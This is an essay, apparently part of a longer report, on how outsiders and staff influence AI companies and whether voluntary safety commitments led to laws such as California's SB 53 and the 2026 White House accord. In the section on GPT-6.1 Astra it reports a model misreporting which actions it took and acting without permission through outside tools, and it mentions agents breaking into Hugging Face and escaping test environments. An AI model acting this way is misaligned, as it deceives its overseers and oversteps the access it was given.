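In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which by Hoffman's count was more than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Later that year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* recommended $3.75 million over three years for a nonprofit that worked only on AI risk.

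Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director and visit about once a week. He planned to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. When Elon Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four remaining directors.

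Another aim was to make work on AI risk more respectable by linking it to a leading laboratory, which fits Hoffman's description of the deal as "mutual validation".

Open Philanthropy set itself the sensible test of whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. It planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, but none seems to be public. In a later online discussion, one participant recalled hearing Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, say that the board seat had led to positive changes she couldn't describe because of a nondisclosure agreement. Outsiders can't assess this claim because it is second-hand and the changes are undisclosed.

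The grant may have done harm by speeding OpenAI up. Someone on Open Philanthropy's side of the deal, who had reread the correspondence, thought OpenAI would certainly have existed anyway. Without the grant, this person thought, it would probably have raised money from investors and created its for-profit arm sooner, so the grant may have slowed it down. A sceptic replied that more money buys more attempts at a breakthrough. If each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of success, a laboratory with $100 million has a 63 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough. Another $30 million raises that to 73 per cent, but would add almost nothing for a laboratory that already had $1 billion.

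OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which would make Open Philanthropy's grant roughly a fifth of the total. This weakens Hoffman's premise that the grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, but it also makes it harder to argue that the grant did not affect OpenAI's progress.

Critics also objected to the personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed when it announced the grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships may have helped the two organisations communicate, as Open Philanthropy expected, but they also meant that Karnofsky, as a director, had to supervise the employer of his housemates, one of whom was his future brother-in-law.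 Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors, including Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

The OpenAI directors who voted to remove Altman had, on paper, about as much power as anyone trying to influence a company could hope for. They sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, and their duty was to its mission rather than to investors. But within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had invested some $13 billion in OpenAI and was offering them jobs. The crisis also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares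 that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and Toner and two of the others who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff and Microsoft's computers. They also gave employees no detailed explanation, so a board that had prepared more might have done better. OpenAI later gave a board committee the power to delay releases over safety concerns. Directors could use this power without putting the whole company at risk.

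The crisis is weaker evidence about safety itself. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If she is right, the board had lost its influence long before the vote, because it didn't know enough about the company's products to improve them.

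### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Advocacy groups have also tried to influence companies by joining bodies the companies set up. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with charities and academics. When the digital rights organisation Access Now joined, it hoped to help write evidence-based policies, but said ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards.

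Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year. Its resignation letter said it had learned from the other members but did not find that the partnership had "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also saw a shrinking role for civil society. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and members disagreed so widely that the partnership's publications were little use to it. More governments were becoming open to such bans, and Access Now wanted to put its effort into pursuing them.

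The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that the organisation worked closely with companies to change their behaviour. VentureBeat noted that the partnership rarely disclosed which members contributed to a position paper, which makes any one member's influence almost impossible to trace.

Access Now's letter is unusually direct evidence that membership can reduce outside pressure, because the group itself said that campaigning was a better use of its time. Events that year supported its judgement. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, all members of the partnership, ended or suspended sales of facial recognition to American police after mass protests over the killing of George Floyd. But Access Now wanted bans, which a body that included the sellers was never likely to recommend. A group that wanted better testing of the software might have judged the year a success.

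### The dispute over safety jobs

Far more people try to influence AI companies by working for them than by joining their boards. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* and the discussion below it quote at length from an 80,000 Hours article that defends this choice. The article argues that a leading but careful AI project could be "a huge force for good", that people learn a great deal at AI companies, and that many roles there mainly reduce risk. It says slower progress would be better, all else equal, but that some work to make models more useful is harmless or even helps safety. It also urges readers to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm.

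The essay gives four reasons to stay away:

- Safety methods can't catch up with models that keep growing more complex.
- Safety research often makes products more useful, so it also helps a company to compete.
- Managers under commercial pressure can move safety staff to other work.
- A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealists and persuade politicians.

The critic also complained that 80,000 Hours listed jobs in product research and IT support at these companies as "handpicked" ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. People could click through to apply without reading the cautions. 80,000 Hours removed one engineering job that looked more focused on capabilities than it had when first listed, but kept most of the others.

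One reader answered that if a safety-minded person turns down a job, somebody less worried will take it, leaving the company looking just as responsible but with a staff that is a little less cautious on average. The reader thought that even a job improving models' abilities could be worth taking, because engineers in those jobs see work that safety teams may not, and colleagues can't dismiss their concerns as part of their job. The critic replied that the reader was considering only one person's choice, when career advisers could warn a whole community.

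Both arguments can be right, because one person's refusal to join changes little, while a thousand refusals might leave a company short of rare skills. But a boycott needs wide agreement, and most potential recruits have never shared the critic's view. The reader's argument also implies that a recruit adds only what the next candidate would not have added, and nobody has measured that difference for safety jobs.

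### The promise to OpenAI's safety team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received the 20 per cent of computing power it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

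The promise had been smaller than it sounded. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total supply grew at that rate, it would be roughly 300 times as large after four years, and a fifth of the 2023 supply would be less than 0.1 per cent of it. The wording also set no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could refuse requests in the first year and still say it intended to keep the promise. Staff had no better way to enforce it than the public did.

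A few days after the resignations, OpenAI (2024) published a safety update for the Seoul summit, which said its safety work had always taken place across the company. Breaking up one team need not reduce the total amount of safety work, but OpenAI gave no figure for computing power that would show whether it had. Other safety researchers also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated by August that about 16 people were still working on long-term safety, down from around 30.

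Leike joined Anthropic, as did OpenAI co-founder John Schulman that summer. Their moves support the claim that companies that neglect safety lose talented people to rivals. But the threat of losing them did not secure the computing power, and OpenAI kept growing after they left.

### The employees' letter

By July 2026, concern had spread well beyond safety teams. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that at one point listed 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such development. By early August, Willison reported 1,324 signatures.

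A letter signed by workers at several companies gets around one objection a lone employee faces, that rivals would carry on regardless. But the signatories of this letter asked very little of their own employers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that they did not ask any company to slow down at that time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they didn't want a pause, only the option of one. Schulman, by then at another company, went further in a personal comment and said he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

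The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so the letter was more than staff putting pressure on their bosses. Executives who feel trapped in a race have their own reasons to want a rule that binds everyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, the day after publication, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development.

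The signature of OpenAI's chief scientist evidently did not determine how the company lobbied, which is a reason for caution about what such statements achieve. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who says technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

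### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The strongest recent example of staff affecting a release came on 28 September 2026. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing.

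Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. In other respects it was better than earlier models, especially at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

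This is a clearer change to a release than anything in the public record of outside evaluators. Several explanations fit it.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inside staff | Researchers found the problem, and the head of safety systems explained the decision | Why managers accepted the cost this time |
| Recent incidents | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the new model shared their habit of going too far | Why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September |
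| Legal exposure | Laws in California and Europe now covered OpenAI, and officials were investigating it | Why the decision turned on these two test results |
| Ordinary business | Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, and OpenAI was short of computing power | Why it dropped a model that was better at most tasks |

The incidents had already changed OpenAI's behaviour by August, when it paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) described this as the company's first pause in development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named the incident as one of two developments that showed the growing risks. The other was early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking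 ability, at which OpenAI's own policy called for a pause. That voluntary commitment may therefore have contributed to the August pause, alongside the incident.

OpenAI has also described pausing internal use of an earlier model after it misbehaved while working on long tasks inside the company. OpenAI then built stricter tests from those failures, and improving the model on them made it safer in practice. Because staff turn incidents into tests and then run them, it is hard to separate the effect of their work from the effect of the incidents.

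Legal exposure was probably part of the background. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fitted California's AI transparency law and the European code of practice. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate by the time of the August pause. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI that month. A company that knowingly released a more deceptive model would create evidence for anyone who later sued it. But neither the Californian law nor the European code sets a maximum level of deception, and Jain gave no legal reason. Companies seldom say they acted on their lawyers' advice, though, so her silence is only weak evidence against a legal motive.

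The commercial explanation for the cancelled upgrade deserves more attention than it has had. A coding agent that hides what it did creates work for the customer. OpenAI was also struggling to serve its existing customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. With a strong model already on sale and too few computers to run it, OpenAI gave up less by cancelling an upgrade than it would have a year earlier.

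Of these explanations, the summer's incidents best explain why OpenAI was ready to act, while the staff's tests gave it the findings it acted on. Without the tests, nobody would have known that the model had got worse, but managers might still have released it with a warning if the incidents hadn't happened. The case is weaker evidence for bringing outsiders into a company out of concern about catastrophe, because any careful software company would employ people to check whether its agent tells the truth.

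OpenAI lost little by cancelling GPT-6.1. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks later. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the cancellation, argued that companies should have to document safety before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If those rules delayed a model that OpenAI badly needed, that would be a better test of durability than the loss of GPT-6.1 was.

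### What keeps insiders quiet

Staff who lose an argument can tell the public, but it may cost them a lot. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said these shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. OpenAI also said it had never taken back anyone's shares, though the threat alone can keep people quiet.

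Owning shares discourages criticism even without such a clause. An employee whose savings are mostly in one AI company loses money if a warning persuades customers to leave or legislators to act. The richer the company becomes, the more its staff have to lose, including those who joined only to make it safer.

Confidentiality agreements usually still apply after someone leaves a company. They protect real trade secrets, but they also cover the evidence a critic would need, such as test results or refused requests for computing power. A critic who obeys the agreement can say only that things are bad, which the company can call vague. The agreements also prevent supporters of engagement from showing what they achieved, as the account of Karnofsky's board seat illustrates.

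Companies also control who speaks for them. The comments on the employees' letter carry a notice that people made them in a personal capacity. Even directors can come under pressure for mild public criticism, which makes it harder for them to warn the public about anything worse. A few weeks before the 2023 crisis, Altman reprimanded Toner over an academic paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, because he thought it was damaging while American regulators were investigating the company.

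Social ties are a gentler form of influence. People at AI companies, safety organisations and funders often share friends and sometimes homes, so a public accusation may hurt someone the critic knows socially. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* adds that long hours among well-paid colleagues make it hard to keep an independent view. Its example is a safety researcher who offered to read a long argument that AI can't be controlled, but never found the time. But the researcher may not have thought it worth reading.

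### Those who leave and those who stay

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. According to Axios, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He stayed at the company, which he believed was trying its best.

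The two men agree about the risk, so Coxon's resignation doesn't suggest that people who leave know of a danger their colleagues deny. They disagree about whether Anthropic is acting responsibly, and a sample of only people who left or only people who stayed will give a misleading picture of that question.

Suppose a company has 100 safety staff and managers overrule half of them on something important. If 30 of those 50 resign, along with 5 of the others, then 30 of the 35 who leave (86 per cent) will say that managers overruled them. Only 20 of the 65 who stay (31 per cent) will say so, and the true figure is 50 per cent. A journalist who interviews former employees will think the company worse than it is, while a recruit who asks current employees will think it better.

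Resignations also change the company. In this example, most of the people who lost an argument have left, and their replacements know what happened to them. Managers may then meet less resistance and take this as a sign that relations have improved.

Leike and Schulman left OpenAI in 2024, while Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen stayed and became its chief scientist and chief research officer. Two years later, all four signed the July letter asking for the means to slow AI down. To find out which pair had done more in the meantime, researchers would need a record of what safety staff recommended and what managers then decided, covering both those who stayed and those who left. No AI company appears to publish such a record.

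## Whether voluntary practice led to laws or took their place

Karnofsky hoped lawmakers would use voluntary safety practices as a prototype for legal requirements, while critics expected lawmakers to use them as an excuse to do nothing. These predictions can be tested against the public record of legislatures, which is better than that of companies. Bills go through published drafts, companies write letters about them, and governors give reasons for vetoes.

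Most of the evidence comes from three decisions, each made on 29 September. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a weaker one in 2025. In 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, five months after Anthropic published its first RSP. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety and security protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue violators.

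The protocol closely resembled a frontier safety framework, which helped supporters show that the bill was practical. Wiener said he was asking large AI companies to do what they had already committed to doing. In August 2024, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the protocols were similar to policies that it, Google and OpenAI had already adopted. Anthropic added that some companies still had no such policy and that nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs, which helped show that the bill was needed.

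The companies that opposed the bill relied mainly on other arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate these risks, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also objected, and Meta warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly.

Anthropic also objected to an earlier draft. It wanted legislators to drop a planned new agency and to punish companies for disasters instead of regulating their precautions in advance. Wiener accepted several of its requests, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic, which had done the most to establish the voluntary model, therefore helped to weaken the bill but also made it easier to pass. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged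 Newsom to sign it.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols. He did not give their voluntary commitments as a reason for the veto, including the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a month earlier with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body. The closest he came was to mention guidance that the institute was developing.

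Newsom's veto message may have left out his real motives. It began with how many of the world's leading AI companies are in California, and those companies had lobbied him hard. A general impression that they were being careful could also have influenced him. But SB 1047 is the strong bill that came closest to becoming law, and in the public record its supporters used voluntary commitments as an argument more than its opponents did.

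### What later laws took from company policies

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" and report serious incidents to the state.

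The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| Element | Voluntary source | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
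|---|---|---|---|
| A written policy | Seoul: publish a safety framework | Publish a framework and follow it | Write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Danger thresholds | Seoul: say when a risk becomes intolerable | Describe how the company sets and checks thresholds | Define measurable levels of risk |
| Safeguards | RSP: "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place" | Describe how test results determine safeguards | Apply safeguards throughout the model's life |
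| Theft of model weights | RSP: security standards for each level | Describe security practices | Set a security goal and meet it |
| If safeguards fall short | Seoul: do not develop or deploy the model | Review the safeguards before deployment | Go ahead only if the company finds the risks acceptable |

The last row of the table shows that a law can omit much of a voluntary promise. SB 53 requires companies to describe their danger thresholds and how they keep risks below them, as the Seoul commitments did. It also says that a company may use "multiple-tiered thresholds", which describes Anthropic's AI Safety Levels well. But it leaves out the promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. A company must review whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to deploy a model, but the law doesn't forbid deployment if they are inadequate.

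The EU code retains a commitment similar to the Seoul promise. A company that signs the code agrees to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company writes its own criteria for that judgment, which the AI Office can question.

Karnofsky has observed that the laws require companies to have a policy of this kind, but don't require specific, ambitious safeguards. That describes SB 53 well and the EU code less well. SB 1047 would have gone well beyond this by banning unreasonable risk and requiring yearly audits.

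A modest law in one state can also limit what another state requires, as California's did in New York. The RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the New York assembly, originally forbade companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that copied much of California's text. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York still requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also created an office to oversee the companies.

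The voluntary frameworks clearly shaped what these laws contain, but it is less clear that they caused anyone to legislate. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day companies announced their Seoul promises, so those promises can't have persuaded Europe to regulate. They did help fill in the details of the code that followed. California's legislature had passed a stronger bill before SB 53, so there was already demand for a law. The frameworks made it easier to write a second bill that the governor would sign.

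A law can also protect voluntary practices from competitive pressure. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, and that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic also stood to gain because the bill would impose on its rivals a burden it had already accepted.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

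SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so wording they once wrote for themselves can now matter in court. A year before the first public accusation under the law, a dispute over that wording would have affected only a company's reputation. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable at hacking, and The Midas Project said the company had skipped safeguards that its framework required for such models. OpenAI said that it had complied, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only when a model could also act on its own for long periods.

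Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that private lawyers have also used SB 53, arguing in a class action over the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously.

However, the maximum penalty for a violation is only $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. A company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It had written a separate compliance document for California and kept its RSP as a voluntary policy, so its more ambitious promises were outside the text that the state can most easily enforce.

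A law built this way may even discourage companies from writing demanding frameworks, because these give prosecutors more to check than vague ones do. Stelling and colleagues had already found the frameworks full of phrases such as "may consider", and SB 53 gives companies a legal reason to keep them.

### Voluntary action in exchange for fewer laws

Companies have sometimes openly asked for voluntary cooperation to replace binding rules. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that AI companies work voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. That August, it suggested that California treat a company as compliant with state rules if the company had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom still signed SB 53 the following month.

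The March proposal combined heading off regulation with federal preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws, including those already in force. A company that keeps its promises might head off a law, but only the federal government can preempt state laws.

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States have kept legislating, though Duball notes that they focus on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions.

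The companies' political spending is also some evidence of how much they expect from voluntary promises. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that opposes strict state rules, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group's first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

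Spending on this scale suggests that the industry's opponents of regulation did not trust voluntary safety frameworks to satisfy legislators and prevent new laws. It also makes it harder to measure whether voluntary practice prevented regulation, since a bill that fails after heavy lobbying might have failed without any safety promises.

### How the 2026 accord came about

The US government returned to voluntary agreements in the summer of 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments. On 4 August, officials met the leading companies to discuss how the government could review advanced models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the meeting produced a voluntary framework, and smaller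 companies were unhappy about the secrecy. A secret agreement is a poor model for a law because legislators and rival companies cannot read it.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in the development of the most advanced models, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call. This was an unusual opening for legislation because the industry had warned for years about the burden of regulation. Now some of its leaders were saying that competition was pushing them to move faster than was safe, a problem that a binding law can solve.

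Another voluntary agreement followed. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump hosted the companies on 29 September and published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

The signatories promised four things:

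- controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
- an internal team with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems;
- assessment by an independent outsider;
- an independent committee of the board to review how well the controls are working.

The White House announced no means of enforcing these promises. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. He also said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although METR had already reported on four companies' internal models.

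Duball notes that on the day the accord was signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. That report casts some doubt on the claim about self-policing.

The dates were set later. Trump named the heads of an AI task force on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), and the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, it agreed a timetable with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

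| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and dates for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to hold a meeting of independent directors on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

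The timetable makes the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which set no dates. But most of the deadlines are for starting something. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. A company could meet every deadline without changing how it trains or releases a model.

The accord's promise of outside audits goes beyond American law. SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, because California's legislature left out the yearly audit in SB 1047. If the auditors do serious work, the accord could make up for that omission. But OpenAI's promise to hire an auditor is hard to reconcile with its lobbying, according to Bores, against state bills that would make outside audits compulsory. An audit constrains a company far less when the company can choose the auditor and stop whenever it likes.

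### How critics and supporters read the accord

The main criticism comes from Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026). He objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is a more basic problem than the lack of penalties, because even a fine for breaking the accord would achieve little if each company could decide what its controls should cover. SB 53 has much the same weakness.

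In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says that it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Four days earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a piece on Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for advanced AI, he had written that a federal law could help both consumers and industry if it overrode state laws.

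Together, the accord and preemption could leave the public with less protection than it has now. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act and put nothing stronger in their place, the accord's unenforceable promises would be most of what remained. Londono wants a federal standard, but if Congress preempted state laws before passing one, supporters of those laws would lose their bargaining power.

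The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes a position between Wheeler's and Londono's. It accepts that self-regulation could work but says the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. This agrees with Kolcava's conclusion that voluntary targets achieve more when binding rules follow a failure to meet them.

### A standards body for the industry

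An industry body that writes rules and checks whether its members follow them could add enforcement without a new government regulator. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Brokers must belong to it to do business with the public, and it can fine or expel them.

A few weeks before the accord, Frazier (2026) argued in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, written for Cato, that new bodies should deal only with clear market failures or with cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development. There is also a constitutional difficulty, because American courts limit how much coercive power the government can hand to a private organisation. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage until FINRA's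 government supervisor had reviewed the case.

A self-regulatory body for AI modeled on FINRA would have power over companies that wanted to leave only if a law required membership. Without such a law, it would be a voluntary industry group like the Frontier Model Forum, but with written rules. The proposal is therefore not a complete alternative to legislation, though Congress might find it easier to pass a short law creating such a body than a long one setting every technical standard.

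The companies that joined would also influence the rules, because they know the most about the technology and the body would need their expertise. They could use that influence to set standards they already meet, or standards that new competitors can't afford to meet. Independent board members and a supervisor with the power to reject rules would reduce that risk.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

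In November, Amodei went further than the accord and outlined a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. Anthropic already has voluntary versions of several of the proposed law's provisions.

| What the law would require | Closest voluntary practice at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Outside testing, with evaluators inside the companies | METR staff with access like an employee's |
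| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | A trial of a 14-day wait |
| Government power to block risky training | None, though Anthropic has delayed one training run by its own choice |

This is the closest federal politics has come so far to Karnofsky's prototype theory. A company tried several measures, found them workable, and then asked the government to impose them on everyone. The last row shows the limit of this method, because a company cannot try out a government veto on itself.

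David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. He had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025. The charge is that Anthropic wants rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. Anthropic does have an interest here. It already pays for evaluators and reports, so a law would raise its costs less than those of a company starting from nothing. A compulsory wait for all companies might also keep Anthropic at or near the front of the race.

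Other facts weigh against the charge. A wait that begins when a company has a much stronger model would fall first on the leading company, and a government power to block training could cost that company a great deal. Whether the law would hurt small companies depends on its scope. SB 53 exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and a federal law could do the same. A company can also want a rule because it both helps its business and makes the world safer, and the motive matters less than whether the rule would work.

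Critics of voluntary commitments say that companies use them to avoid laws, while Sacks says that Anthropic uses its safety work to get laws passed. Both suspicions make Anthropic's testimony less useful to legislators, which gives independent evaluators a reason to argue for a law themselves.

### Cause of inaction or response to it

Voluntary action forestalls a law only if the law had some chance of passing without it. The accord fairly clearly did not forestall one, at least in the autumn of 2026. Trump had rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, well before anyone drafted the accord. He had also backed preemption of state laws. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and Congress remains at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals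 in an earlier House task force report and that consensus was "elusive", but he did not say that the companies' promises had made a law unnecessary.

If the president opposes a bill, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Even if the accord reassured a few legislators, their votes would not have changed the outcome. The accord filled a gap that existed because a strong law was already unlikely, and in the earlier worked example, that is when a voluntary practice is most likely to improve safety.

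But Trump did use self-policing to justify his position, which Newsom had not done in 2024. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president likewise praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even if self-policing did not cause Trump's position, it can help prolong it. If another incident leads to calls for a law in 2027, officials can answer that auditors have only just started work.

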